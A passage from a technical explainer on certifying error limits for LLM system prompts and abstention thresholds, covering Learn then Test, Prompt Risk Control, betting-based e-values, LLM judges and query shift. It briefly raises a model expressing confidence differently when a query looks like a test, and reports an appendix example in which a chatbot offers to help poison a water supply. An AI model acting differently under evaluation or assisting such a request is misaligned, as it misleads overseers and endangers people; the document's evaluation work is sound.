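Fixed-order testing adds the third prompt to the approved set but drops the fifth, which has the lowest observed error rate. The guarantee still holds with a bad order, but the operator can be left with few or no approved prompts.

Unlike confidence thresholds, which run from strict to lenient, prompts have no natural order. The operator can rank them by their error rate on the selection set, lowest first. Luck has inflated those scores, but the guarantee still holds because the selection set and the test use different queries. Angelopoulos and colleagues similarly suggest setting aside part of the data to learn the order.

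They also describe compromises. The operator can start at several points in the order and divide $\delta$ equally among them. Alternatively, the operator can give each candidate a share of $\delta$ at the start and, after approving a candidate, pass its share on to related ones. Either method would suit a list with several families of similar prompts, where one bad family shouldn't block the others.

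### Testing selective error

The same test applies to a model that may abstain. The loss defined earlier assigns 0 to a right answer, $\alpha$ to an abstention and 1 to a wrong answer. Its mean is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the selective error is at most $\alpha$, so the operator can use this loss directly in Learn then Test.

When coverage is low, the test can require a lot of data. GPT-5 mini had 29% coverage and a selective error of 22% when the prompt permitted it to say "I don't know". Suppose the operator wants to certify a selective error limit of 25% for this one prompt with $\delta = 0.05$. If the validation results matched those rates, the test would need roughly the following numbers of queries.

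| Test | Data used | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | All queries, three-valued loss | 20,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | All queries, three-valued loss | 6,700 |
| Hoeffding | Answered queries only | 5,700 |
| Exact binomial | Answered queries only | 2,000 |

The empirical Bernstein bound uses the measured variance of the losses, which is small here because 71% of them equal 0.25. It is still better to discard the abstentions and apply the exact binomial test to the remaining answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this in their experiment on selective error, and ignore thresholds that leave fewer than 25 answers.

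The operator can also require a minimum coverage by giving each abstention a loss of 1, setting a limit on the mean loss, and computing a second p-value for each prompt. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the larger of the two p-values is valid for testing the claim that the prompt breaks at least one of the limits, so the operator doesn't have to divide $\delta$ again when a prompt must pass both tests. Zollo and colleagues recommend dividing $\delta$ by the number of prompt-and-loss pairs. This is necessary if the operator wants a separate bound on every loss, for example to add the bounds together, but it is stricter than a pass-or-fail decision requires.

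The test can also be applied only to confident answers instead of to all answered questions. Suppose a prompt leads the model to state a confidence of 0.9 or more on 600 of 1,000 queries. With one candidate and $\delta = 0.05$, the exact test certifies that at most 10% of such answers are wrong if the operator finds no more than 47 errors among the 600. This is a guarantee about the model's stated confidence, but only for values of 0.9 or more.

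### Choosing among the approved prompts

The guarantee covers all the approved prompts at once, so it holds however the operator chooses among them. For example, the operator can score them for helpfulness on the same validation queries and deploy the most helpful one.

Reversing these steps would break the guarantee. Suppose the operator first picks the most helpful of 20 prompts on the validation set, then tests only that prompt with a cutoff of 0.05. If helpful replies also tend to be correct, the chosen prompt will probably be one whose error rate happens to look low on these queries. The test has to account for all 20 candidates, because any of them could have been chosen.

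The guarantee also doesn't cover the selected prompt's helpfulness score. Selection inflates this score, as in any search, so a reliable estimate has to come from new queries.

### Bounding the whole loss distribution

Learn then Test, as described so far, limits only the mean loss. Prompt Risk Control bounds the entire distribution of losses in order to limit tail risks or inequality. For each prompt, Zollo and colleagues sort the validation losses and construct a curve that, with high probability, lies on or above the true quantile function everywhere. The quantile function gives the value at risk (VaR) at every level $\beta$.

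The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method gives the simplest such curve. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true share of losses at or below any value is no more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

smaller than the observed share. The true VaR at level $\beta$ is therefore at most the observed loss at level $\beta + \varepsilon$. For 20 prompts and 3,500 queries, with $\delta = 0.05$ divided by 20, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.029. To prove that at least 92.5% of replies have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less, the operator would need to see such scores on 95.4% of the validation replies.

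A curve of this kind can bound several risks. Its height at one point bounds the VaR, and its average height from $\beta$ to 1 bounds the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the Gini coefficient, the operator also needs a curve below the true quantile function, because inequality depends on small losses as well as large ones. These bounds all hold simultaneously, so the operator can read several off the same curve without further correction.

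The simple curve is weakest at the top of the loss distribution. Above the level $1-\varepsilon$ the data provide no limit, so the curve jumps to the highest possible loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.029$, this affects 29% of the worst tenth of queries. For a loss that ranges from 0 to 1, the bound on the 90% CVaR therefore can't be below 0.29, even if every observed loss is zero. For the chatbot experiment, Zollo and colleagues instead used the Berk–Jones bound, a curve whose margin narrows towards the ends of the distribution.

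If the only requirement is a VaR limit fixed in advance, the operator doesn't need the whole curve. Requiring 92.5% of replies to have a toxicity of at most 0.05 is the same as limiting the mean of a 0-or-1 loss, "toxicity above 0.05", to 7.5%. With the exact binomial test, about 93.7% of the 3,500 validation replies would have to meet the toxicity limit, instead of 95.4%.

### What Prompt Risk Control's experiments tested

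Zollo and colleagues' first experiment was on code generation and did not compare prompts. They used a single system prompt to instruct CodeLlama-7b to write code that produced a specified output, first without examples and then with three. For each problem the model wrote ten programs, and the loss was 0 if at least one passed all the tests and 1 otherwise. In each of 100 trials, the researchers drew 500 validation problems at random, computed an upper bound on the error rate with $\delta = 0.05$, and compared it with the error rate on the remaining problems. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound was close to the rate on the remaining problems, and closer than the Hoeffding bound, which adds 5.5 percentage points to the error rate observed on 500 problems.

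The chatbot experiment described earlier used the full procedure, including choosing the most helpful approved prompt on the same queries. The queries came from a public Anthropic dataset of requests to an assistant. One model, Detoxify, scored each reply's toxicity, and another scored its helpfulness. The toxicity limit therefore applies to Detoxify's scores rather than human judgments of toxicity, and it allows up to 7.5% of replies to be arbitrarily bad.

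In the third experiment, Falcon-40B summarized patients' medical questions, and the validation set had 500 questions. The loss was based on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. Among the prompts that met the Gini limit, the researchers chose the one with the best average ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L is a weak measure of medical quality, because a summary can share most of its words with the reference and still name the wrong drug.

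None of these experiments guarantees calibration. The losses were failed tests, toxicity and missing wording, and the researchers didn't ask the models for their confidence. The models also date from 2023 or earlier. The statistical argument still applies to current models because it uses only the losses, but the choice of prompt may matter more or less for them, and a different number of candidates may pass.

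### Certifying a confidence threshold instead

An operator who has settled on a prompt can use the validation set to certify a confidence threshold for withholding answers. Wang and colleagues, in *COIN*, do this for a fixed model and prompt. For each threshold, they count the accepted answers, $m$, and the wrong ones among them, $w$. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives an upper limit on the true selective error, namely the largest error rate $r$ for which

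$$\Pr[\text{Bin}(m, r) \le w] \ge \delta.$$

They start with the strictest threshold and relax it as long as this upper limit stays at or below $\alpha$. This is fixed-order testing, so they don't need to divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds.

A very strict threshold is a poor starting point because it accepts too few answers for any test to certify. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, certification requires at least 29 answers even if all of them are correct, because $0.9^{28} \approx 0.052$ and $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. An operator who starts with fewer will have to stop immediately. Starting at a threshold that accepts a few hundred answers is safer, provided that the operator chooses it from the confidence scores and not from the verdicts.

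Wang and colleagues tested the method on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using $\delta = 0.05$ and half of each question set for validation. With Qwen2.5-14B on Commonsense QA and an error limit of 15%, the accepted answers included 85% of the right ones. At a limit of 19% they included every right answer, because the model's overall error rate was only about 16.5% and the software no longer had to withhold anything. When the researchers used a tenth of the data for validation, the average error rate at the 15% limit was 13% on Commonsense QA and 10% on trivia questions.

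One of their comparisons is misleading. With Vicuna-13B on Commonsense QA and an error limit of 25%, a version based on Hoeffding's inequality kept 92% of right answers, while the sharper Clopper–Pearson version kept 79%. Hoeffding's bound is never lower than Clopper–Pearson's, so it can't accept more answers from the same data. The scoring probably explains the result, because it counted a trial as zero if the error rate on the test questions exceeded the limit. The Clopper–Pearson version runs closer to the limit, so it exceeds it more often on a finite test set, even when its true risk is acceptable.

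*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which a model labels the part of a batch of data it can handle reliably and people label the rest. The method compares the model's confidence in each new answer with its confidence in the validation answers it got wrong. If very few of those wrong answers had such high confidence, the new answer gets a low p-value. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the expected share of errors in a selection, then determines how many answers to accept, with an adjustment for the model's overall error rate.

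They tried three prompts with Qwen3-32B on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, and set a limit of 10%.

| Prompt | Error rate, all answers | Error rate, accepted answers | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.46% | 9.97% | 82.99% |
| 2 | 21.48% | 9.94% | 82.58% |
| 3 | 22.10% | 10.00% | 79.18% |

The method kept errors at the limit under every prompt, and the choice of prompt affected only how many right answers it accepted. Accuracy was only 0.6 percentage points lower with the third prompt, so the model's confidence may also have separated right from wrong answers less well. All three prompts asked, in different words, for only the letter of an option. Larger changes to a system prompt could make a larger difference.

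Huang and colleagues' guarantee holds only on average over many runs. With 1,000 validation questions, the error rate among accepted labels exceeded 10% in 48% of runs and 11.4% in a tenth of runs. With 100 validation questions, it exceeded 13.8% in a tenth of runs. Huang and colleagues also tested an older method that keeps the error rate below the limit with 80% probability. On the same task, its accepted labels had an average error rate of 7.6% and included 76% of the right answers, compared with 83% for their own method. An operator who will run the procedure once and rely on the result should probably accept this modest loss.

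An operator can also combine the two approaches. Suppose the operator has 20 prompts and ten thresholds for each. Treating these as 200 separate candidates would lower the Bonferroni cutoff to 0.00025. If the operator instead tests each prompt's thresholds in order, from strict to lenient, $\delta$ only has to be divided by the number of prompts, so the cutoff stays at 0.0025. The operator can then deploy the certified combination of prompt and threshold with which the model answers the most questions.

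### When no prompt passes

An empty approved set doesn't prove that every candidate breaks the limit, because the test can only provide evidence that a prompt is safe. The true risks may be too high, or they may be acceptable but too close to the limit to confirm with the available data. For example, if the limit is 10% and there are 20 candidates, a prompt with a true error rate of 8% would need about 1,800 queries to have an even chance of approval with the exact binomial test, and about 7,500 with Hoeffding's.

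If the observed risk is well above the limit for every prompt, more data won't help. The operator can still let the model abstain, but there is a minimum to how often it must do so. Suppose the model gets a share $\mu$ of all questions wrong and the software withholds a share $a$ of the answers. In the best case every withheld answer is wrong, which leaves $\mu - a$ errors among $1 - a$ answers. To keep selective error at or below $\alpha$, the operator needs

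$$\frac{\mu - a}{1 - a} \le \alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

With an error rate of 30% and a limit of 10%, the software must withhold at least 22% of answers. With Prompt C from the earlier example, it had to withhold 40%, because 16 of the 40 low-confidence answers were right.

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) proves this minimum for general losses and shows how often it matters. The study tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks, including finding names in text, extracting data into a fixed format, and answering factual questions. Combining these with six confidence scores and limits from 5% to 20% gave 716 settings. With $\delta = 0.1$, Hoeffding's inequality certified a threshold in 51 settings, the empirical Bernstein bound in 72, and a test based on e-values in 80, or 11%. No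 certified threshold exceeded its limit on the test data.

Most of the failures were on tasks where the models made far too many errors to begin with. The table shows the five smaller models' average loss on three of the tasks, and the smallest share of answers they would have to withhold to meet a 10% limit.

| Task | Average loss | Minimum withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 0.03 | 0% |
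| Finding names in news text | 0.36 | 28% |
| Questions typed into a search engine | 0.80 | 78% |

The confidence scores added to the difficulty. Two scores based on token probabilities were little better than chance on every task except data extraction, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62. Agreement between repeated answers did better, with an AUROC of up to 0.82 on trivia questions. A prompt can help by lowering the error rate, which reduces the minimum, or by making the confidence scores better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, which brings the software closer to that minimum.

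These results overstate how often certification is impossible. Kotte tested thresholds from strict to lenient, beginning with the first that accepted at least 20 answers, and stopped at the first failure. With 20 answers and no errors, the Hoeffding bound in the study is still 27%, and lowering it to 10% takes 150 answers without an error. Some scans may therefore have stopped before reaching a threshold that would have passed. Two of the tasks also had only 400 questions, 240 of them for choosing the threshold.

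Before paying for validation labels, an operator can use the error rate on the search queries to estimate roughly how likely an empty set is and how often the model would have to abstain. If the best prompt gets 25% of those queries wrong and the service needs a limit of 5%, at least 21% of queries will have to go to a person, and it may be better to look for a more accurate model first.

If the set turns out to be empty by a small margin, the operator may be able to accept a higher limit without new data. With Hoeffding's inequality and the Bonferroni correction, each prompt's true risk is at most

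$$\hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}},$$

and with probability at least $1-\delta$ this holds for all $K$ prompts together. The candidate that failed with an observed error rate of 5% on 1,000 queries has an upper bound of 10.5%, and the operator can legitimately deploy it with that figure as the limit. This doesn't work after fixed-order testing, where the stopping point depends on the limit, or with the three-valued loss, which has the limit built into it. Nor may the operator keep adding queries and repeating the same test until something passes, because each attempt is another chance for a bad prompt to succeed by luck.

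## Getting a guarantee from fewer labels

Testing 20 prompts on 1,000 queries produces 20,000 responses to grade. If software can grade them by comparing them with a reference answer for each query, 1,000 human labels are enough for all 20 prompts. Otherwise, people have to make up to 20,000 judgments, though some may be unnecessary. For example, if the loss counts only wrong answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more, a response with lower confidence has a loss of 0 whether it is right or wrong, so nobody needs to check it.

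The operator can use even fewer labels by testing promising prompts first, stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, or having another model do most of the scoring.

### Testing promising prompts first

The Bonferroni correction divides the failure probability $\delta$ equally among all candidates, including those nobody would want to deploy. Pareto testing, from *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, removes such candidates before the test. The operator splits the scored queries into two parts, then takes four steps.

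1. On the first part, estimate each candidate's risk and anything else that matters, such as its cost.
2. Drop every candidate that another one beats, meaning that the other is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The remaining candidates form the estimated Pareto frontier.
3. Rank these candidates by their p-values on the first part, smallest first. If several risks have limits, use each candidate's largest p-value.
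4. On the second part, test the candidates in this order with the full cutoff $\delta$, and stop at the first failure.

Suppose four prompts of 400, 300, 250 and 80 tokens have estimated error rates of 4%, 7%, 5% and 8%. The procedure excludes the 300-token prompt because the 250-token prompt is shorter and has a lower estimated error rate. It then tests the 400-, 250- and 80-token prompts in that order. When error rate and length are the only two criteria, the order always runs from the lowest estimated error rate to the shortest prompt, so the last prompt to pass is also the shortest approved one.

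Pareto testing has the same guarantee as any fixed-order test and the same weakness, which is that it stops at the first failure. An additional drawback is that the queries used for ranking don't count as evidence.

In *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Selection via Hypothesis Testing on Reliability Graphs*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2025) replace the single order with a graph. An arrow from one prompt to another means that the first is probably more reliable. Their method builds the graph by comparing prompts in pairs, using the first part of the data and prior opinions about which prompt in a pair is better. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank items from pairwise comparisons, gives each prompt a score, and the scores determine each prompt's level in the graph. A regression then links each prompt to those on the level above that best predict its reliability. Testing starts at the top.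 When a prompt fails, the procedure skips everything below it but continues along other branches.

The researchers tested this method on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, with an error limit of 20%. A large Llama 3 model wrote 100 instruction templates, and a smaller one used them to label the reviews. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the prior information by predicting which template in each pair was more likely to produce a correct label. The researchers used 1,000 reviews to build the graph and 1,000 to test the templates, then picked the shortest template that passed. Over 100 random splits of the data, the graph method consistently found shorter templates than Pareto testing or ordinary Learn then Test. All three methods used the same amount of data, so the experiment shows that the graph made the test more powerful but doesn't measure how many labels it could save.

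The graph method also has a weaker guarantee. Learn then Test, in its usual form, limits the chance of approving any bad prompt. The graph method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad prompts among the approved ones, to 10% in this experiment. Suppose ten prompts are approved every time and the shortest is always the only bad one. The false discovery rate is exactly 10%, but an operator who deploys the shortest prompt always gets a bad one. Pareto testing with the stronger guarantee is safer for an operator who will deploy a single prompt.

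Like a bad testing order, a wrong prior ranking reduces power (the chance of approving prompts that are good enough) but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Farzaneh and Simeone state in their later monograph that the limit on false discoveries holds no matter how inaccurate the prior opinions or the graph are. A graph can also limit this loss of power. If it has two separate branches, a bad prompt blocks only the prompts below it, whereas a bad prompt that comes second in a single order will probably block every prompt after it.

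### Why repeated checks break a p-value

An operator who pays for each label will want to check the results as they arrive and stop once a prompt passes. Ordinary p-values aren't valid when used this way, because every extra check is another chance to pass by luck. If a prompt's error rate is barely above the limit, it wrongly passes a single planned check with a cutoff of 0.05 at most 5% of the time. If the operator checks at several equally spaced points and approves the prompt the first time it passes, the probability of a false approval rises to about 8% with two checks and 17% with ten, under a normal approximation. Farzaneh and Simeone note that this probability approaches 1 as the checks continue.

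Hsu and Shekhar (2026) point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that confidence intervals designed for a fixed number of queries have the same problem.

### Betting on a prompt

An e-value is a measure of evidence that can remain valid under repeated checks. It is a non-negative number calculated from the data, and its average is at most 1 if the prompt breaks the limit. By Markov's inequality, the e-value of such a prompt reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the operator therefore approves a prompt when its e-value reaches 20.

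One way to build an e-value is to imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each query that the prompt is safe. After query $t$, with loss $L_t$ between 0 and 1, the gambler's wealth is

$$E_t = E_{t-1}\,\bigl[1 + \mu_t(\alpha - L_t)\bigr], \qquad E_0 = 1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk limit and $\mu_t$, the stake, lies between 0 and $1/(1-\alpha)$. If the true risk $R$ is above $\alpha$, each bet multiplies the wealth by $1+\mu_t(\alpha-R)$ on average, which is less than 1. The game is then unfavourable, and no rule for when to quit can make it favourable. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the operator checks after every query.

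With a limit of 10% and a stake of 0.5, a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. Here are six queries:

| Query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| E-value | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

A prompt that makes no mistakes reaches 20 after 62 queries. Each mistake takes about 12 more right answers to make up.

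If the true error rate is 5%, the betting test takes about 180 queries on average to approve the prompt. An exact binomial test with a fixed number of queries needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of approving it. However, an unlucky run of the betting test can take more than 300 queries. The betting test is also less powerful when the number of queries is fixed. On 300 queries, the binomial test approves a prompt with up to 21 errors, while the final e-value reaches 20 only if there are 18 or fewer.

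A larger stake makes wealth grow faster after right answers but shrink more after wrong ones. Near the maximum stake, which is 1.11 here, the gambler loses almost everything after one wrong answer. The stake can depend on earlier results, but the gambler must set it before seeing the next one. Software usually estimates the risk from past losses and chooses the stake that should make the logarithm of the wealth grow fastest.

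### Adaptive Learn then Test

*Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2024) uses these bets to decide which candidates to test and when to stop. Each candidate starts with an e-value of 1, and the procedure repeats the following steps.

1. Choose a candidate. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, take the unapproved one with the highest e-value. Otherwise, take an unapproved one at random, so that a slow starter still gets a chance.
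2. Run it on a new query, score the response, and update its e-value.
3. Approve every candidate whose e-value has ever reached $K/\delta$, where $K$ is the number of candidates. This is the Bonferroni correction in terms of e-values. With 20 prompts and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is 400.
4. Stop when enough candidates have passed or the budget runs out.

The guarantee is the same as for ordinary Learn then Test, no matter how the operator chooses candidates or when the procedure stops. A poor rule for choosing candidates wastes queries, but the probability of a false approval is still at most $\delta$.

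Farzaneh and Simeone tested the procedure on 20 configurations of a wireless network scheduler, with a failure probability of 10% and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The adaptive procedure took about 335 rounds to find half as many reliable configurations as they found in 2,000 rounds of testing configurations chosen at random. When they limited the false discovery rate instead, it took about 150 rounds. Zecchin and colleagues report that their method also needed only a fraction of the testing rounds to match ordinary Learn then Test in prompt selection.

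How much this saves depends on how the service scores responses. If a person judges each one, every avoided round saves a judgment. If the queries have reference answers, one label per query works for all the prompts, so concentrating on a few prompts mainly saves model calls. Adaptive testing also leaves the operator with much more data on some prompts than on others. An operator who stops at the first approval gets a prompt that was quick to certify, which may not be the most helpful one.

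Choosing queries at random is a sensible default. Hsu and Shekhar tested rules that use earlier models' answers to pick the next benchmark question, aiming to measure a new model's accuracy with fewer questions. On some datasets, picking questions at random worked better than the more adaptive rules. Random queries also suit the betting test above, which assumes that queries come from the same source as those in deployment.

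### How a careless judge approves a bad prompt

Another way to save human labels is to have a language model judge the responses. Suppose the error limit is 10% and a prompt's true error rate is 12%. The judge never rejects a right answer but misses a fifth of the wrong ones. It will find an error rate of

$$0.12 \times 0.8 = 9.6\%,$$

which appears to meet the limit. Any prompt with a true error rate below 12.5% would appear to meet it.

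Collecting more judged responses makes the problem worse. The table shows how often the 12% prompt would pass an exact binomial test with $\delta = 0.05$ if the operator treated the judge's verdicts as correct.

| Judged responses | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 50,000 | 91% |

With correct labels, the chance would be below 5% at every sample size. The test accounts for random variation, which shrinks as the sample grows, but it can't detect a judge that is consistently too lenient.

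In *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) saw the effect when choosing among compressed versions of a Llama model. They wanted the smallest version that lost at most 10% of the original's performance on trivia questions. Selecting by the judge's average alone led to versions that exceeded this limit, and the excess grew as the judge got worse. Selecting by the average of a small set of real labels also led to versions that exceeded it, because a plain average does not account for chance.

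The size of the error can also differ between prompts. A judge may miss more mistakes when a response sounds confident, which would make a prompt that encourages confidence look better than it is. An operator who has measured the judge's accuracy under one prompt therefore shouldn't assume it holds for the others.

### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate the judge's error and correct for it. For one prompt, let $J$ be the loss according to the judge and $L$ the loss according to a person. The judge scores $N$ unlabelled responses and also the $n$ responses that people have labelled. The estimated risk is

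$$\hat R = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J_j}_{\text{judge's average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i - J_i)}_{\text{correction}}.$$

If both samples come from the same source, the judge's bias cancels out on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is.

In the example, suppose the judge marks 9.6% of 10,000 responses as errors. People label another 500 responses and find 60 errors, of which the judge missed 12. The correction is $12/500 = 2.4\%$, which brings the estimate to 12%. Its standard error is about 0.75 percentage points, compared with 1.45 for the 500 human labels alone. Reaching that precision without the judge would take about 1,900 human labels.

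Fewer labels are enough because the judge and the people rarely disagree, so the correction varies little. A less accurate judge can make the estimate less precise than using no judge. For example, if the judge gave the wrong verdict on 30% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones, the standard error would be at least 2.2 points, higher than without the judge.

### Deciding how far to trust the judge

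It is surprisingly easy for a judge to be too inaccurate for full use. Park and colleagues describe a simulated case in which the model is wrong 10% of the time, the judge agrees with people 90% of the time, and there are ten judged responses for each human label. From these figures, one can calculate the variance that each human label contributes to the estimate:

| Use of the judge | Variance per human label |
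|---|---|
| None | 0.090 |
| Half weight | 0.059 |
| Full weight | 0.108 |

A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time is worse than no judge if it is given full weight. The model's errors are rare, so a judge that is wrong 10% of the time makes as many mistakes as the model. As a rough rule, the full correction helps only if the judge disagrees with people less often than the model is wrong. Giving the judge half weight still cuts the variance by about a third.

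Park and colleagues' method, R-AutoEval+, finds a suitable weight during the test. For a weight $\rho$ between 0 and 1, each human label gives the score

$$\ell_\rho = \rho\,\bar J + L - \rho J,$$

where $\bar J$ is the judge's average loss on a batch of unlabelled responses. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 applies the full correction. The average score equals the true risk for every weight, so any of these scores can replace the loss in the betting test. The scores can fall below 0 or above 1, which means that the maximum stake has to be lower.

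R-AutoEval+ in effect divides the starting money among several gamblers, each using a different weight, and adds up their wealth. Gamblers with suitable weights soon hold most of the total. In the simulated case, most of the money went to gamblers with weights near 0.9 when the judge agreed with people 99% of the time, near 0.5 at 90% agreement, and near 0 at 70%.

Park and colleagues prove that their method needs no more human labels than either ignoring the judge or using the full correction, but the proof applies only as the failure probability becomes very small. With ten gamblers who start with equal shares, the total can be as little as a tenth of what it would be if the best one had started with all the money. Growing tenfold took about 140 queries in the earlier betting example, so at $\delta = 0.05$ the extra queries needed to make up this difference could outweigh the benefit of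 a mediocre judge.

They tested the method on 25 prompt templates for a small Llama model, with a larger one as the judge. The tasks were simple, such as those used to test whether a model can infer an instruction from examples. They used 200 queries with real labels and nine judged responses for each. R-AutoEval+ consistently approved shorter templates than the tests that ignored the judge or used the full correction, and all the methods kept the error rate within the limit. For each task, the researchers set the limit to the lowest of several levels at which the full correction, with the best judge, approved at least one template. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but an operator has to fix the limit before seeing the results.

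The largest savings come from a simulation. Farzaneh and Simeone tested 20 wireless network configurations, of which 16 were reliable. With 80 real labels, the full correction certified 94% of the reliable configurations. Using real labels alone certified 59%, and still less than 80% with 2,000 labels. R-AutoEval+ caught up with the full correction after fewer than 50 labels. However, the simulated judge was unrealistically good. Its score followed the true loss so closely that the correction removed about 99% of the variance. A language model that gives right-or-wrong verdicts would need to agree with people almost every time to remove nearly as much.

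An operator can estimate the benefit in advance by having people label a few hundred responses from the search queries and comparing the judge's disagreement rate with the model's error rate. The operator can also combine the judge with the other ways of saving labels. In the experiment on compressed models, Park and colleagues used R-AutoEval+ to test the versions in a fixed order, from largest to smallest. An operator could similarly rank the prompts on the search queries and test them in that order with corrected scores. They could stop labelling a prompt's responses once its e-value reaches $1/\delta$. The operator should set a maximum number of labels per prompt in advance, because a prompt that never reaches the threshold would otherwise hold up the test indefinitely.

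## Keeping the guarantee valid in deployment

A statistical guarantee applies to the service as the operator tested it. If the queries, context or model later change, the true risk can exceed the limit even though the test was sound.

### What has to stay the same

The tests assume that live queries are independent draws from the same distribution as the validation queries, and that everything else about the service is the same as in testing. For Prompt Risk Control, Zollo and colleagues also specify that the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, must not change after testing, and that nobody may have modified the model without the operator's knowledge. The context must match too, including the system prompt, the examples, earlier turns of the conversation, any retrieved documents and any instructions that users add.

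Settings are the easiest part to control because the operator chooses them. Software can log the temperature, maximum reply length and reasoning effort with each response and raise an alarm if they differ from the tested values. Changing these settings can affect confidence as well as accuracy. For example, a higher temperature usually makes repeated answers agree less often, so a cutoff based on agreement will withhold more answers than it did in testing.

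A model might also express confidence differently when a query looks like a test. Operators can reduce this risk by drawing validation queries from real traffic and sending them in the same format as live queries. They can then compare average confidence and abstention rates between testing and deployment, which requires no labels.

### When the queries change

Suppose 80% of a support service's validation queries were about billing and 20% were technical. The model got 5% of the billing questions and 20% of the technical ones wrong, so its error rate was 8%. If a new product makes the live mix half and half, the error rate rises to 12.5%, even though the model handles each type as well as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the mix of queries changes but the right answer to each query stays the same.

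The operator can check for such a shift by training a small classifier to tell validation queries from recent live ones. If the classifier does clearly better than chance on queries it hasn't seen, the mix has changed. The best remedy is usually to score a new sample of live queries. If that isn't possible, the operator can use Zollo and colleagues' method to reweight the old scores so that they represent the new mix. The method has five steps and requires scored validation queries and a sample of unscored live ones.

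1. **Estimate the weights.** The weight of a query $x$ is its probability in live use divided by its probability in the validation data. In the example, this is $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ for billing questions and $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ for technical ones. In practice, the method uses a classifier to calculate an interval for each weight. With probability at least $1-\delta_w$, all the intervals contain the true weights. The method uses their midpoints, $\hat w(x)$.
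2. **Thin out the scored queries.** Keep each one with probability $\hat w(x)/b$, where $b$ is at least as large as the largest weight. With $b = 2.5$, the operator keeps every technical question and a quarter of the billing ones. On average, 1,000 scored queries become 400, half of each type, with an error rate of 12.5%.
3. **Bound the remaining losses.** Construct the same kind of curve as in ordinary Prompt Risk Control, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.
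4. **Allow for errors in the weights.** Let $\varepsilon$ be the width of the widest interval from step 1, which must be below 1. If the curve proves that at least a share $\tilde F(\ell)$ of the kept losses are $\ell$ or less, then the share in live use is at least

$$\max\left\{\tilde F(\ell) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},\; 0\right\}.$$

5. **Calculate the risk from the adjusted curve.** The result holds with probability at least $1-\delta-\delta_w$.

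(The paper prints "min" instead of "max" in step 4, which must be a slip, because the proven share could then never be above zero.)

Steps 2 and 4 can make limits harder to prove. Thinning leaves about $n/b$ of the $n$ scored queries, so if one kind of query is 50 times as common in live use, 10,000 scored queries shrink to about 200. The correction in step 4 is the same at every level of the curve, which makes limits on the worst responses especially hard to prove. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it subtracts about 0.11. To limit the median, the operator then has to prove that 61% of the kept losses meet the limit, which is feasible. To show that 92.5% of live replies meet a toxicity limit, the operator would have to prove it for 103.6% of the kept replies, which is impossible. The 92.5% guarantee needs every interval to be narrower than about 0.07.

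Reweighting also can't correct for a change in the right answers. Zollo and colleagues give the example of a hospital that has unscored notes of its own and scored summaries of another hospital's notes. The share of notes about flu or heat exhaustion may vary with the season, but a good summary of a given note stays the same. But if a company changes its refund policy, the old scores for refund questions no longer apply. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of queries that never appeared in the validation data.

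### A test on hostile queries

Zollo and colleagues tried the method on a large shift. Their scored data were 40,000 requests to an assistant. To represent live queries, they used 38,961 unscored requests from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to elicit harmful replies. They trained the classifier for the weights on 8,000 queries, then bounded the median toxicity under one system prompt chosen in advance. The adjusted bound was designed to hold with 90% probability.

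| Measure | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound from the original queries, without adjustment | 0.00078 |
| Adjusted bound | 0.01541 |
| Observed on new red-team queries | 0.00083 |

The unadjusted bound failed, but only by about 6%. The adjusted bound held but was almost 19 times the observed value. An operator with a limit of 0.025 could accept the prompt under the adjusted bound, but one with a limit of 0.01 would have to reject it, even though the prompt's observed median was one-twelfth of that limit.

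The median is a weak measure of safety here because it doesn't limit how toxic the worse half of the replies can be. The toxicity scores come from Detoxify, which detects features such as insults, threats and obscenity. In one exchange in the paper's appendix, a user asks how to poison a water supply, and the chatbot offers to help and asks what kind of poisoning the user has in mind. Because the reply is polite, it would probably get a low toxicity score.

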